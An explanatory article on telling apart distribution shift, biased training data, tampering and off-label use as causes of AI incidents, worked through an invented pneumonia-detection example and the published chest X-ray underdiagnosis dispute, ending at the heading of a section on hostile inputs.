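# Distribution shift, biased data, hostile use and scope creep: telling the causes of AI incidents apart

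## What distribution shift means, and why it is confused with other causes

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning system was trained on and the data it receives in use. Investigators often cite it as the cause when a deployed AI system fails. They may also conclude that the training data misrepresented the people the system was meant to serve, that someone attacked or manipulated the system, or that its users gave it a task it wasn't designed for. These explanations overlap because biased sampling, an attacker and a new use can each produce a distribution shift. The recorded cause still matters because it helps determine what should be fixed and who should fix it.

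In an invented case, a company sells software that flags chest X-rays that seem to show pneumonia. In the company's own tests, 69% of the flagged patients had the disease. A chain of walk-in clinics installs the software, and by the following summer its doctors find pneumonia in only 32% of flagged patients. The chain asks four investigators to find out why. One notes that the winter wave of infections has passed, so pneumonia is rarer than when the company collected its data. Another finds that the company had added extra sick patients to its data, making their share higher than in any clinic. A third suspects a billing contractor, who earns a fee on every follow-up scan and could have altered images to trigger more flags. The fourth discovers that the clinics have started using the software on job applicants, although the company offered it only for patients with a cough and a fever. Each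 investigator could write "distribution shift" on the incident form and be right, provided their explanation is true.

### Four kinds of mismatch

The input to a system, written x, is whatever it reads: here, an image. The outcome y is what it tries to predict, here pneumonia or no pneumonia; machine-learning writers also call it the label. Training data are the past pairs of x and y from which the system learned, and deployment is the stage at which a customer puts it to work on new inputs. The joint distribution P(x,y) gives the frequency of every pairing of input and outcome. It factors in two ways:

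P(x,y) = P(y|x) P(x) = P(x|y) P(y)

P(x) and P(y) are the overall frequencies of inputs and outcomes. P(y|x) is the probability of an outcome given the input, and P(x|y) is the probability of an input given the outcome.

A distribution shift occurs when P(x,y) in training differs from P(x,y) in use. The older name, "dataset shift", dates from the first book-length treatment of the subject, *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) proposed it as the general term for any such difference. The definition covers harmless differences as well as harmful ones. Writers on the subject classify the differences by which factor of P(x,y) changed.

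**Covariate shift** means that P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same. In the opening chapter of the 2009 book, Amos Storkey gives the example of predicting lung cancer from smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke and how heavily, but not the risk that goes with a given habit. Storkey argues that a model which has captured the true P(y|x) needs no adjustment in this case. A model that only approximates it may do worse after the shift. For example, a straight line fitted to curved data can be accurate where training examples were plentiful and badly wrong elsewhere, so its errors grow when covariate shift brings more inputs from the poorly fitted regions. Sometimes the training data contain no examples from the new region. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) cites a vision model that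 was trained on daytime images and then has to work at night.

**Label shift** means that P(y) changes while P(x|y) stays the same. The outcomes become more or less frequent, but each still produces the same kinds of input. Moreno-Torres and colleagues call this prior probability shift (their Definition 3). The clinics' figures fit it exactly. Suppose the software flags 90% of patients who have pneumonia (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of those who do not (its specificity). Precision is the share of flags that are correct.

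- With a prevalence of 20%, 200 patients in every 1,000 have pneumonia and the software flags 180 of them. It also flags 80 of the 800 who are free of it. Precision is 180 out of 260, or 69%.
- With a prevalence of 5%, 50 patients have pneumonia and the software flags 45. It also flags 95 of the 950 who are free of it. Precision is 45 out of 140, or 32%.

The software has not changed between the two lines. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) proves that under label shift, any fixed model keeps the same error rates among the truly sick and among the truly healthy, because its output depends on the disease only through the image. Overall accuracy is also the same, at 900 correct verdicts in 1,000 both times, so while the doctors lost patience, an operator who monitored only accuracy would notice nothing.

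The same result lets an analyst estimate the new prevalence without any new diagnoses. If p is the prevalence, the share of patients flagged should be 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p). At the clinics, 14% of patients are flagged, which gives a prevalence of 5%. This estimate is valid only if the change was label shift and the flags are correlated with the disease.

**Concept drift** means that P(y|x) changes, so the same input becomes associated with a different outcome. For example, a film recommender using old viewing data would keep suggesting Westerns after they fell out of fashion (Taschin, Lazraq and colleagues, 2025, *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI*). *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (Lyu, Turcan and Wilder, 2026) found that respiratory failure was less strongly associated with hospitalisation for COVID-19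 after the Omicron variant arrived, so a model from before Omicron would give that sign too much weight. Many researchers regard concept drift as the hardest shift to adapt to because, as *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) explains, P(y|x) is what a supervised model is trained to learn.

**Subpopulation shift** means that the same groups occur in training and in use, but in different proportions. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, write the data as a weighted mixture of groups:

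training: α₁P₁ + α₂P₂ + …  use: β₁P₁ + β₂P₂ + …

Each group's distribution (P₁, P₂ and so on) stays fixed, and only the weights change. Suppose a system is correct for 95% of adults and 80% of children. If children go from 10% of its cases to 50%, its overall accuracy drops from 93.5% to 87.5%, even though its accuracy on each group is unchanged.

Subpopulation shift overlaps with the other categories. If the groups are "has pneumonia" and "does not", it is the same as label shift. Yang and colleagues also distinguish two other cases. In one, an attribute happens to go with an outcome in the training data, such as a background that happens to appear behind one kind of bird. In the other, a group is missing from the training data altogether. This stretches the idea of "the same groups in different proportions", since one of the proportions is zero and the model has learned nothing about that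 group. Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models on 12 datasets and found that existing remedies helped with some of these types of shift but not others.

### Which way causation runs

The pneumonia case is label shift because P(x|y) is stable, since pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray in July as in January. It can be mistaken for concept drift because P(y|x) has changed. Flagged patients had a 69% chance of pneumonia in the company's tests, but have a 32% chance at the clinics. Lipton and colleagues describe an everyday version: in an epidemic, a cough is stronger evidence of pneumonia than usual, even though the disease makes people cough just as it always did. To tell label shift from concept drift, an analyst has to decide which of the two factorings describes how the data came about, and that depends on what causes what.

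Moreno-Torres and colleagues sort problems by causal direction. In an X→Y problem, the input causes the outcome, as smoking causes cancer. P(x) and P(y|x) can then change separately, so the possible shifts are covariate shift, in P(x), and concept drift, in P(y|x). In a Y→X problem, the outcome causes the input, as pneumonia causes a shadow on the lung. P(y) and P(x|y) can then change separately. A change in P(y) gives label shift, while they also call a change in P(x|y) concept drift, as when a disease begins to look different on X-rays. Their definitions limit covariate shift to X→Y problems and label shift to Y→X problems.

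This assumes that one process sets how common a cause is, that another turns the cause into its effect, and that a change to one need not affect the other. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012), by Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues, worked out the implications for covariate shift and concept drift. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) concludes that we should expect P(y|x) to stay the same only where x causes y. An exception arises when the input fully determines the outcome. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that the conditions for covariate shift and label shift can then both hold. For example, a clear photograph of a cat still shows a cat if cats become more or less common.

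In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) suggest a practical way to tell whether a model predicts cause from effect or effect from cause, which is to ask whether the label would have been different if someone had edited the image beforehand. Editing a photograph of a skin lesion cannot change a biopsy result, so a model that predicts biopsy results from photographs predicts cause from effect. The edit would influence a dermatologist who looks at the photograph and labels it "benign", "suspicious" or "malignant", so a model that predicts those labels predicts effect from cause. Different things can go wrong with the two models, even if the photographs and the disease are the same. For the model trained on biopsy results, the disease may become more or less common, or its appearance may change. For the model trained on dermatologists' labels, the mix of patients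 may change, or doctors in different places may grade by different standards, which is called annotation shift. A new scanner can disrupt either model.

The causal direction is not always clear. Castro and colleagues give the example of labels that a hospital extracts from radiologists' written reports. The image seems to cause the report, but the radiologist may have relied on a blood test that is not in the data. Even textbook cases are open to argument. Moreno-Torres and colleagues classify credit-card fraud as an X→Y problem, reasoning that the user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. One could equally argue that the theft of the card leads to the unusual purchases, as Storkey does for spam, where being spam determines the words in the message. Anyone who classifies the shift after a failure has assumed a causal direction, usually without saying so.

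### When nobody recorded the group

Subpopulation shift is easy to recognise if the data include a column for the group. Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies*, examine what happens without one. Their setting is a model that learned from the patients of one hospital and moves to another, where patients differ in income and background. Writing u for the group, what the model learns is an average:

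P(y|x) = Σᵤ P(y|x,u) P(u|x)

Suppose that, among patients with identical charts, those who can see a doctor early have a 10% risk of a bad outcome and those who cannot have a 40% risk. At the first hospital, 80% of the patients with that chart can see a doctor early, so their average risk is 16%. At the second hospital only 30% can, so the average risk is 31%. The risk within each group is the same at both hospitals, but an analyst who has only the charts and outcomes would find nearly twice the risk for the same chart at the second hospital and report concept drift.

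Alabdulmohsin and colleagues show that the usual adjustments for covariate shift and label shift each leave an error in this situation, because both P(y|x) and P(x|y) differ between the two hospitals. A stand-in for the missing group, such as the region where a patient lives, can be enough to work out the right predictions for the second hospital when combined with intermediate information, such as a physician's summary. The first hospital must have recorded both, and several technical conditions must hold.

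Whether a change counts as concept drift therefore depends on which inputs someone chose to record. The Omicron finding may be an example. If the data included the virus variant, the link between respiratory failure and hospitalisation might be stable within each variant, and the change would then be in the mix of variants. Without the variant in the data, a change in the link and a change in the mix look the same.

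### One vocabulary, several meanings

Readers cannot assume that an incident report uses any of these terms as defined above. Moreno-Torres and colleagues wrote their paper because the literature had no settled vocabulary. They found half a dozen names for dataset shift, including "concept drift" and "fracture points". They also found seven definitions of covariate shift, one of which requires P(y|x) to change, while the others hold it fixed or do not mention it. Later writers have added more names.

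| Term | Other names for it | Clashing uses of the term |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Population drift, population shift | A change in the outcome given the input; a synonym for sample selection bias |
| Label shift | Prior probability shift, prevalence shift, target shift | A change in outcome frequencies with the outcome given the input held fixed; the arrival of a new class |
| Concept drift | Concept shift, functional relation change, class definition change | Any distribution shift whatever |
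| Subpopulation shift | Subgroup shift, mixture component shift | Includes groups absent from the training data |

Moreno-Torres and colleagues set out to end the confusion over terms, but their paper defines label shift in two ways. Definition 3 holds P(x|y) fixed, while the summary at the end holds P(y|x) fixed. The second version cannot be what they meant. P(y) is the sum of P(y|x)P(x) over all inputs, so if P(y|x) is fixed, P(y) can change only when P(x) does, which is covariate shift. The second version would also exclude the pneumonia example, in which the meaning of a flag plainly changes. Taschin and colleagues still make this mistake, defining label shift with P(y|x) fixed, while *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models*, from the same year, fixes P(x|y).

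Loose definitions also distort any tally of causes. Lyu and colleagues cite evidence that concept shift is the main contributor to lost performance across many real examples, but they define it as any difference in P(y|x) between two settings. Taken literally, that definition includes the clinics' summer lull, even though neither the disease nor its appearance on film changed. A report that states which distribution changed, P(x), P(y), P(y|x) or P(x|y), is safer than one that relies on a name such as "concept shift".

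### A mismatch and its cause

The most important disagreement for investigators is over sample selection bias, which arises when training examples are picked unevenly from the population the system was meant to serve. Storkey lists it as one form of dataset shift. Lipton and colleagues treat it as another name for covariate shift. Castro and colleagues treat it and dataset shift as separate causes of mismatched data. Moreno-Torres and colleagues class it as a cause of dataset shift, writing that selection bias and changing environments can lead to shifts but "do not constitute dataset shift themselves".

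That last position is the one an investigation needs. "Shift" describes how two sets of data differ. Biased sampling, an attacker or a new use is an account of how they came to differ. The two answers have to stay apart because neither determines the other. Hodge and colleagues list four sources of covariate shift in autonomous vehicles and robots:

- a fault in the equipment, such as a camera that blurs or a module that supplies Celsius where the system expects Fahrenheit;
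- weather beyond what the designers allowed for;
- sampling that left some conditions under-represented;
- a move to another domain, such as a car for American roads that someone imports to Britain.

All four causes can change P(x) while leaving P(y|x) intact, so a statistical test that detects covariate shift can't show which one is responsible. A single cause can also produce several kinds of shift at once. Castro and colleagues imagine a tumour-outlining model trained on a research hospital's high-resolution scans of mostly older patients, then used in ordinary clinics where both the scanners and the patients are different. According to Moreno-Torres and colleagues, attackers can introduce any kind of shift.

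Three different causes could explain the clinics' 32% precision. The end of winter could have lowered the prevalence of pneumonia from 20% to 5%. The padding could also explain it, if clinics always see 5% and the 20% existed only in the company's files. Or the job applicants could have lowered the prevalence to 5%, since three applicants for every patient with a cough are enough if practically none of the applicants has pneumonia. (This assumes that a healthy applicant's X-ray looks much like that of a patient who coughs but has no pneumonia, which may not be quite true.) In all three cases, sensitivity and specificity stay at 90% while precision falls from 69% to 32%. The summer's X-rays and diagnoses alone are not enough to tell which cause is responsible.

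Tampering by the billing contractor would change the data differently. Suppose prevalence is still 20% and, in every 1,000 patients, the contractor has doctored the images of 300 whom the software would have correctly cleared. False flags rise from 80 to 380. Precision is 180 out of 560, which is again 32%, but specificity falls from 90% to about 53%. A check against confirmed diagnoses would show that P(x|y) has changed, so label shift alone can't explain the low precision. The check would not prove that the contractor was responsible, since a badly adjusted scanner could produce the same false shadows by accident. To identify the cause of the shift, the investigators need evidence from outside the data, such as dates, purchase records, access logs and the company's notes on how it recruited patients.

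We have a formal reason to expect such ties. Storkey distinguishes a change in the causes that generate the data from a change in the process that measures or selects the data, and calls the distinction "subtle but important". He then shows how to rewrite a model of selection bias as a model in which the proportions of several sources have changed. To do this, one sorts the cases by how likely they were to be selected and treats each band of likelihood as a source. Storkey thinks this translation is unnatural and prefers to keep the two kinds of model separate, but it means that the same figures can support either a biased sample or a changed world as the explanation. Real failures may also have several causes at once, and analysts have methods for splitting a drop in performance into parts.

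### Mismatch with what?

All of these definitions compare the training data with something else, which has to be specified. Moreno-Torres and colleagues refer to the environment in which the classifier will be deployed, as if there were only one. Safety engineers are more explicit. Before building a vehicle or a robot, they write down its operational design domain, the set of conditions in which they undertake to show that it is safe. Hodge and colleagues compare the training data with this domain, using the example of a traffic-sign detector for cars on the European market. The detector may fail on a Chinese sign, which lies outside the domain. It may fail on a rare European sign that appears in only a handful of training images, which is a gap in the data. It may also fail on a well-covered sign because the engineers' training settings left the model unable to learn it, in which case the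 data has no mismatch.

The diagnosis depends on the declared domain. If the manufacturer had offered the car worldwide, the Chinese sign would be another gap in its data. The domain of a car that is supposed to drive itself anywhere is the whole world, and Hodge and colleagues conclude that nothing lies outside it. The manufacturer of such a car therefore can't blame a failure on someone taking it to the wrong place.

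For any kind of system, the reference population is the people, conditions and period for which the provider offered it, and the natural place to look for this is the provider's statement of intended purpose. In the X-ray example, the cause depends on what the company offered the software for, even though the images, the software and the 32% stay the same. If the company offered it for patients with a cough and a fever, the job applicants are outside the reference population, and the clinics used the software for a purpose it was not sold for. If the company offered it for "adults having a chest X-ray", the applicants are inside the reference population, and their absence from the training set is the company's sampling error.

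The statement should specify the task and the date as well as the people. Hodge and colleagues observe that a cleaning robot and a delivery robot can share a hospital corridor but meet different distributions, because their jobs take them to different things. Lipton and colleagues show why the date matters with a pneumonia predictor trained in August on X-rays from the previous year, when 0.1% of patients had the disease. By January, the model predicts pneumonia in 5% of cases. This is a shift if the reference period is one quiet season. But if the model was promised to work all year round, January is part of an ordinary winter, and the fault is that the training data included too little winter.

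A finding of "distribution shift" at the clinics is therefore incomplete. A usable finding would give the prevalence of pneumonia in the company's training data (20%) and among everyone the clinics X-rayed in June and July (5%). It would also state that the software's sensitivity and specificity had not changed, and that the company had offered it for patients with a cough and a fever, at any time of year.

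## Unrepresentative training data or a changed world

The company's padded files and the end of winter would each produce the same figures at the clinics. The training data never matched the patients if the padding was responsible, but did match them until the season changed if that was the cause.

### How selection produces a shift

The padded files are an example of sample selection bias. Statisticians describe it with a variable s, which equals 1 if a case enters the training set and 0 if it does not. If P(x,y) is the distribution in the population the system is meant to serve, the training data follow

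P(x,y|s=1) = P(s=1|x,y) P(x,y) / P(s=1)

P(s=1|x,y) is the chance that a case with input x and outcome y is picked, and P(s=1) is the share of the whole population that is picked. Moreno-Torres and colleagues distinguish four patterns by what P(s=1|x,y) depends on. Most of the examples below come from Castro and colleagues.

| Selection depends on | Example | Shift it can produce |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the case | A random draw from all patients | None |
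| The input | Discarding blurred or noisy scans | Covariate shift |
| The outcome | Recruiting through hospital admissions, or padding the files with sick patients | Label shift |
| Both | Curating a benchmark by image and diagnosis | Covariate shift, label shift, concept drift or a mixture |

Selection on the input does not change P(y|x). If a company throws away half of its dark scans without looking at the diagnoses, it loses half of the dark scans from sick patients and half of those from healthy ones, so the proportion of sick patients among dark scans stays the same. Selection on the outcome does not change P(x|y), for the same reason. Padding a dataset with pneumonia cases does not change what pneumonia looks like. The X-rays in ChestX-ray14, a widely used public collection, come from a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) research hospital that selects patients by illness. *Underdiagnosis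 bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) quotes the hospital's explanation that its physicians choose patients solely because they have an illness under study.

When selection depends on both x and y, even P(y|x) can change. Moreno-Torres and colleagues take an example from credit scoring, where a lender learns whether someone defaults only if it approves the loan. Suppose 100 applicants submit identical forms and 80 of them would repay. Loan officers interview everyone and get some sense of who is reliable, so they approve 60 of the 80 who would repay and only 5 of the 20 who would default. Of the 65 borrowers, 5 default, or about 8%. A model trained on these loans predicts an 8% risk of default for applicants with that form. If the lender then drops the interviews and approves everyone with that form, 20% default.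 An analyst comparing the old and new loans would see a higher default rate for the same form and report concept drift, although the applicants are as reliable as before.

Real selection seldom fits a single row of the table. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* (a review of bias in imaging AI) cites a survey of articles published between 2015 and 2019, in which the data for imaging models came largely from California, Massachusetts and New York, and 34 states supplied none. Leaving out a state is selection on the input if its patients differ only in something in the model's input, such as age, and selection on the outcome if a disease is simply more common there. Both are likely to be true of some states. Castro and colleagues expect purely random selection, the first row, to be rare in practice, because people who collect data favour some cases unless they take explicit precautions.

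### What selection cannot produce

Selection can make some kinds of case rarer or remove them, but it cannot add new kinds. Formally, the support condition requires that if P(x) is above zero in the training data, it is also above zero in the population. Moreno-Torres and colleagues pair this with a stricter condition on inputs and outcomes together, which requires the ratio of training frequency to population frequency to have an upper limit. By the formula above, the ratio equals P(s=1|x,y)/P(s=1). No probability exceeds 1, so the ratio cannot exceed 1/P(s=1). If a company trained on a tenth of the population, no kind of case can be more than ten times as common in its training data as in the population.

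Some shifts violate the support condition. Suppose a lender trained a model when 18-year-olds could borrow, and a new law then raised the minimum age to 21. The training data includes applicants aged 18 to 20, but today's applicants are all 21 or older. Sampling unevenly from today's applicants could not have produced that data, so selection cannot be the whole explanation and something must have changed.

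The condition works in one direction only. A vision model trained on daytime images that now meets night-time ones does not violate it, because a sampler could have rejected every night-time image. One remark in Moreno-Torres and colleagues' paper has the condition the other way round, but their formula is correct. The condition is therefore a weak test. Whenever the ratio has an upper limit, some selection rule would reproduce the training data exactly. For the clinics, keeping all 50 pneumonia patients in every 1,000 and 200 of the other 950 would give a prevalence of 20%, so their figures cannot rule out selection.

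### The release-day test

One way to tell a biased selection of training data from a changed world is to ask whether the system would have failed on the day of its release if used on the population it was offered for. If so, the fault was already present, and the training data may be the cause. If not, something has changed since the release.

To run the test, investigators need the system as it was at release, along with cases from the reference population at that time and their confirmed outcomes. At the clinics, they could run the software on a full year of X-rays from before the launch. X-rays from the release month alone would not be a fair test, because the company offered the software for use at any time of year. Precision of 32% on the full year's X-rays would point to the padding, while 69% would point to the end of winter or to the job applicants.

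Failure on release day does not prove that the sampling was at fault. The provider may have trained the model badly, or the task may be harder for some patients. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (Petersen, Holm and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes groups for which a model does worse than it could from groups for which even the best possible model would do worse than for others. Under-representation can cause the first problem, but the paper also describes situations in which it does not reduce a model's performance for the under-represented group. A small number of patients from a group in the training data is therefore not enough to establish why the model failed for that group.

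The test is harder to apply when a group is absent from the training data and later becomes common among users. Suppose a provider offers a skin-cancer app to all adults but trained it on nobody over 80. The app is wrong for 5% of younger users and 40% of the over-80s. At release the over-80s are 1% of users, and the overall error rate is 5.35%. Then care homes adopt the app, the over-80s become 30% of users, and the overall error rate rises to 15.5%. The gap in the training data is a cause, because the provider offered the app to the over-80s from the start and it never worked for them. The change in users meant that the gap affected more people. An investigator who runs the test only on the overall error rate will miss the gap and blame only the change in users.

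A virus variant that first appears after release would show the same statistical pattern, because it would be absent from the training data and then common in use. But in this case the world changed after release, so no provider could have collected examples of the variant for training, and the system would have passed the test for every group on release day.

A model can also be out of date at launch because the world changed after its training data was collected. The hospital that supplied ChestX-ray14 took the X-rays between 1992 and 2015. Suppose a company samples such an archive perfectly, but scanners and treatments change before it releases its product. The product fails on release day, so the test points to the training data even though the sampling was unbiased. To distinguish this from selection bias, investigators can apply the test to the collection period and ask whether the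 system would have worked for patients then. An outdated model would have, but a model trained on a biased sample would have failed even then.

All of this depends on accurate outcome records. If the records from release day contain the same errors as the training labels, a system can pass even though it works badly for patients.

### Bias without any shift

US health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for extra help with complex health needs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. The algorithm used the predicted cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for illness. Because Black patients had less access to care, the health system spent less on them than on White patients who were equally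 ill. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

No comparison of training data with deployment data would have revealed this fault. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one costs $10,000 a year and the other, who struggles to get appointments, costs $7,000. A model that predicts both costs exactly will rank the second patient as less in need. If spending follows the same pattern the next year, the predictions will be right again. P(x), P(y) and P(y|x) are unchanged, because y is cost in both years. Investigators will find the fault with the release-day test only if they use illness as the outcome instead of cost.

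In *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, Jones and Glocker (2025) account for this problem in their notation by separating the label Y from the condition Z that it is supposed to record. They point out that a model that made no errors on its training data or on new data from the same distribution would still reproduce any bias in Y.

Annotation shift can go undetected in the same way. When two hospitals grade images by different standards, an analyst can detect the difference by comparing the two. But a single hospital may also apply different standards to different groups of patients. If its doctors overlook a disease more often in women than in men, and continue to do so after the hospital adopts the model, the training records and later records will contain the same bias, so comparing them won't reveal it.

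### The chest X-ray dispute

In 2021 and 2022, researchers argued in the journal *Nature Medicine* over whether a gap between patient groups came from biased models, biased labels or real differences in health. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had trained image classifiers on ChestX-ray14 and two other public collections, MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital and CheXpert from Stanford, and then on all three together, a total of 707,626 images from 129,819 patients. They concentrated on the label "no finding", which means that the X-ray shows no disease. Their underdiagnosis rate for a group g is

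P(model outputs "no finding" | records show a disease, g)

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues split the patients at random into training, validation and test sets, and used a single cut-off for every group. In MIMIC-CXR, the underdiagnosis rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black patients, Hispanic patients and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. It was often higher still for people in two of these groups. Hispanic women, for example, had a higher rate than White women. The other two collections, CheXpert and ChestX-ray14, had no race or insurance data. CheXpert showed a similar pattern for sex and age, but in ChestX-ray14 the highest rates were among men and patients over 80. The researchers suggested that small samples and the hospital's selective admissions might partly explain this.

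They also considered whether the models were merely less accurate for some groups. If so, those groups should have had both more missed disease and more false alarms. Instead, groups with more missed disease generally had fewer false alarms. They took this as evidence that the models selectively marked under-served patients as healthy. They acknowledged that the labels might already contain doctors' biases, and that nobody had checked how well the software that extracted labels from radiologists' reports worked for different groups, but they still held that the models were amplifying an existing bias.

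Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) replied in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* that the experiment could not establish this. They named three differences between groups that could produce the same disparities: population shift (the patients were mostly White and differed in age), prevalence shift and annotation shift. In CheXpert, the share of women over 40 with "no finding" was 7% for White patients and 9% for both Asian and Black patients. Among women under 40, it was 15% for White patients, 14% for Asian patients and 21% for Black patients. They argued that one should expect a single cut-off to produce unequal error rates when differences are this large.

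This is consistent with the result by Lipton and colleagues that label shift doesn't change a model's error rates among the sick or among the healthy. That result holds only if sick patients produce the same kinds of image in both groups, and healthy patients do too. Young and old chests look different, so a model can infer a patient's age from the image and learn the rate of disease at that age.

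A fairly clear X-ray might be six times as common among patients without disease as among patients with it. In a group where 7% have no disease, such an X-ray raises the odds of being healthy from 7:93 to 42:93, a probability of 31%. In a group where 21% have no disease, it raises them from 21:79 to 126:79, or 61%. With a cut-off of 50%, the model marks patients with such an X-ray "no finding" only in the second group, and so misses the sick ones among them. The second group therefore has more missed disease and fewer false alarms, even though every label in this example is correct and so are the model's probabilities. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues attributed this same pattern to selective underdiagnosis.

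The objection also has limits, because the rates by race come from CheXpert, whereas the racial gap in the original study came from MIMIC-CXR. The argument from age does apply to MIMIC-CXR, since *Hybrid Vision Transformer-GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2026) found "no finding" to be 17 percentage points less common in patients aged 60 and over than in younger ones. More importantly, all these rates are based on labels. The rate for young Black women may be 21% because they were healthier, or because doctors overlooked disease in more of them. A model would learn the same rate and make the same errors in either case.

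Bernhardt and colleagues' most damaging point is that a random split drew the training and test labels from the same records, so any labelling bias would affect both. Suppose doctors recorded 250 of a group's 1,000 sick patients as healthy. A model that copies the doctors perfectly will agree with every test label, so its measured underdiagnosis rate will be zero, although it misses a quarter of the sick. A model that detects all 1,000 will appear to raise 250 false alarms. The measured rates can be trusted only if the test labels are accurate, but then the training labels would be accurate too, and the model would have had no labelling bias to learn. Bernhardt and colleagues acknowledge that this does not show the models were fair. Nor can a fair model tested on bad labels explain the original result by itself, because it would show extra false alarms in the under-served groups, and those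 groups had fewer.

There were also doubts about how well the labels matched the radiologists' reports. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, cite evaluations that compared the labelling software's "no finding" label with radiologists' judgements. Its F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, was 76.9% on CheXpert and 54.3% on MIMIC-CXR. They had a radiologist relabel 1,200 MIMIC-CXR reports that the software had marked "no finding". Relabelling can correct the software's misreading of a report, but it can't recover a disease that the original radiologist overlooked, because the report doesn't mention it.

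Zhang and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2021 study, also found that the size and even the direction of a gap depended on the measure. At a fixed cut-off, the model underdiagnosed Black patients more often than White patients. But there was no significant difference in how well it ranked patients without a cut-off, or in how well its probabilities matched the recorded outcomes. This is consistent with a shared cut-off being applied to groups with different recorded rates of disease, but it doesn't show whether those recorded rates are accurate. The model also ranked older patients much less accurately than younger ones, although younger patients had fared worse on underdiagnosis rate.

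A second critique, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (Mukherjee, Shen and colleagues, 2022), came from the NIH hospital that had supplied ChestX-ray14. It argued that a fair assessment has to allow for confounders, which are third factors tied to both the group and the result. Age is an obvious candidate. Suppose a model misses disease in 30% of sick patients under 40 and in 15% of older ones, whatever their race. If half of the sick Black patients and a fifth of the sick White patients are under 40, the underdiagnosis rates are 22.5% and 18%. A comparison by race alone would show a racial gap that is entirely due to age.

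The original researchers published a reply to both critiques. Lee (2022) writes in *Diagnosis*, a news report for *The Pathologist*, that they accepted several points, particularly about prevalence shift, the difficulty of training on biased data and the use of automatic labels. They maintained that the datasets contain biases that developers must address before clinics use such models. Both sides accept that the gaps are real as measured and that the data may be biased. They still disagree about whether the gaps are evidence of algorithmic underdiagnosis.

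Later studies have not settled the cause of the gap. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested a newer model trained on images and text. On MIMIC-CXR, the underdiagnosis rates of women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 differed by around 20%. The gap is therefore not limited to the 2021 models, but finding it again in the same records cannot show what causes it. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) suggested another possible cause, the way staff take and process the images, and found that correcting for such factors reduced the underdiagnosis bias.

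### Prevalence, presentation and annotation

The critics later developed their objection into a general account of biased datasets. In *No Fair Lunch*, Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023) sort the differences between groups of patients by whether they arise in how common the disease is, how it looks, or how people or software label it. For each source, they give an example of a difference that a model should learn from and one that it should not.

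| Disparity | A difference the model should use | A distortion it should not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people | Unequal access to skin clinics skews how common a disease appears in each racial group |
| Presentation | Breast cancer looks different in men and women because breast density differs | Some regions refer patients for ultrasound later, when the disease is more advanced |
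| Annotation | Doctors take age into account when diagnosing osteoporosis | Labelling software makes more mistakes on reports in some languages |

The two examples in each row have the same causal structure, so an analyst cannot tell from the records alone which one applies. Jones and colleagues suggest asking whether the difference would remain in an unbiased deployment. Age would still predict Alzheimer's disease, but the effect of unequal access to clinics would disappear. They call a model fair if it would work perfectly on data without the unfair influences.

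This turns a problem of fairness into one of distribution shift, even when the real data show no shift. For the cost-predicting algorithm, one would compare the actual records with hypothetical ones in which spending followed need. But somebody first has to decide which influences are unfair. Jones and colleagues say that this takes knowledge of the disease and probably the advice of a medical ethicist.

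Whether a model reproduces a labelling bias also depends on whether it can recognise the group. Jones and Glocker start from the same average over groups as Alabdulmohsin and colleagues. It weights each group's risk by the probability, given the image, that the patient belongs to that group. If the model can identify the group from the image, that probability is close to 1 for one group, and the model can learn a separate rule for each group, including one based on bad labels. If the image contains no information about the group, all groups share one rule, and correct labels in one group can make up for errors in another.

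To test this, Jones and Glocker took eleven combinations of a medical image collection and a patient characteristic. In each, they relabelled a random 25% of the sick patients in one group as healthy, trained ten models on the altered labels and ten on the originals, and tested all of them on correct labels. They also scored how easily a classifier could identify the group, with 0.5 meaning guessing and 1 meaning perfect. Scores ranged from 0.642 for sex in one set of eye images to 0.986 for sex in MIMIC-CXR. Where the score was below 0.9, the altered labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy. The mislabelled group lost more accuracy as the score rose, while the other group was mostly unharmed.

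Age, race and sex all scored above 0.9 in the chest X-ray collections. Chest X-ray models could therefore easily copy doctors' errors about particular groups, as Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues feared. The experiment cannot show that their models did so, because the only labels Jones and Glocker knew to be wrong were the ones they had changed.

They also prove a limit on one popular remedy, stopping a model from using information about the group. If the test data follow the same distribution as the training data, removing group information that the model would otherwise have used always loses something useful for predicting the recorded label. A hospital that tests such a correction on its own held-out records should therefore expect accuracy to fall, even if the correction has removed a real bias.

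## Hostile inputs or natural change

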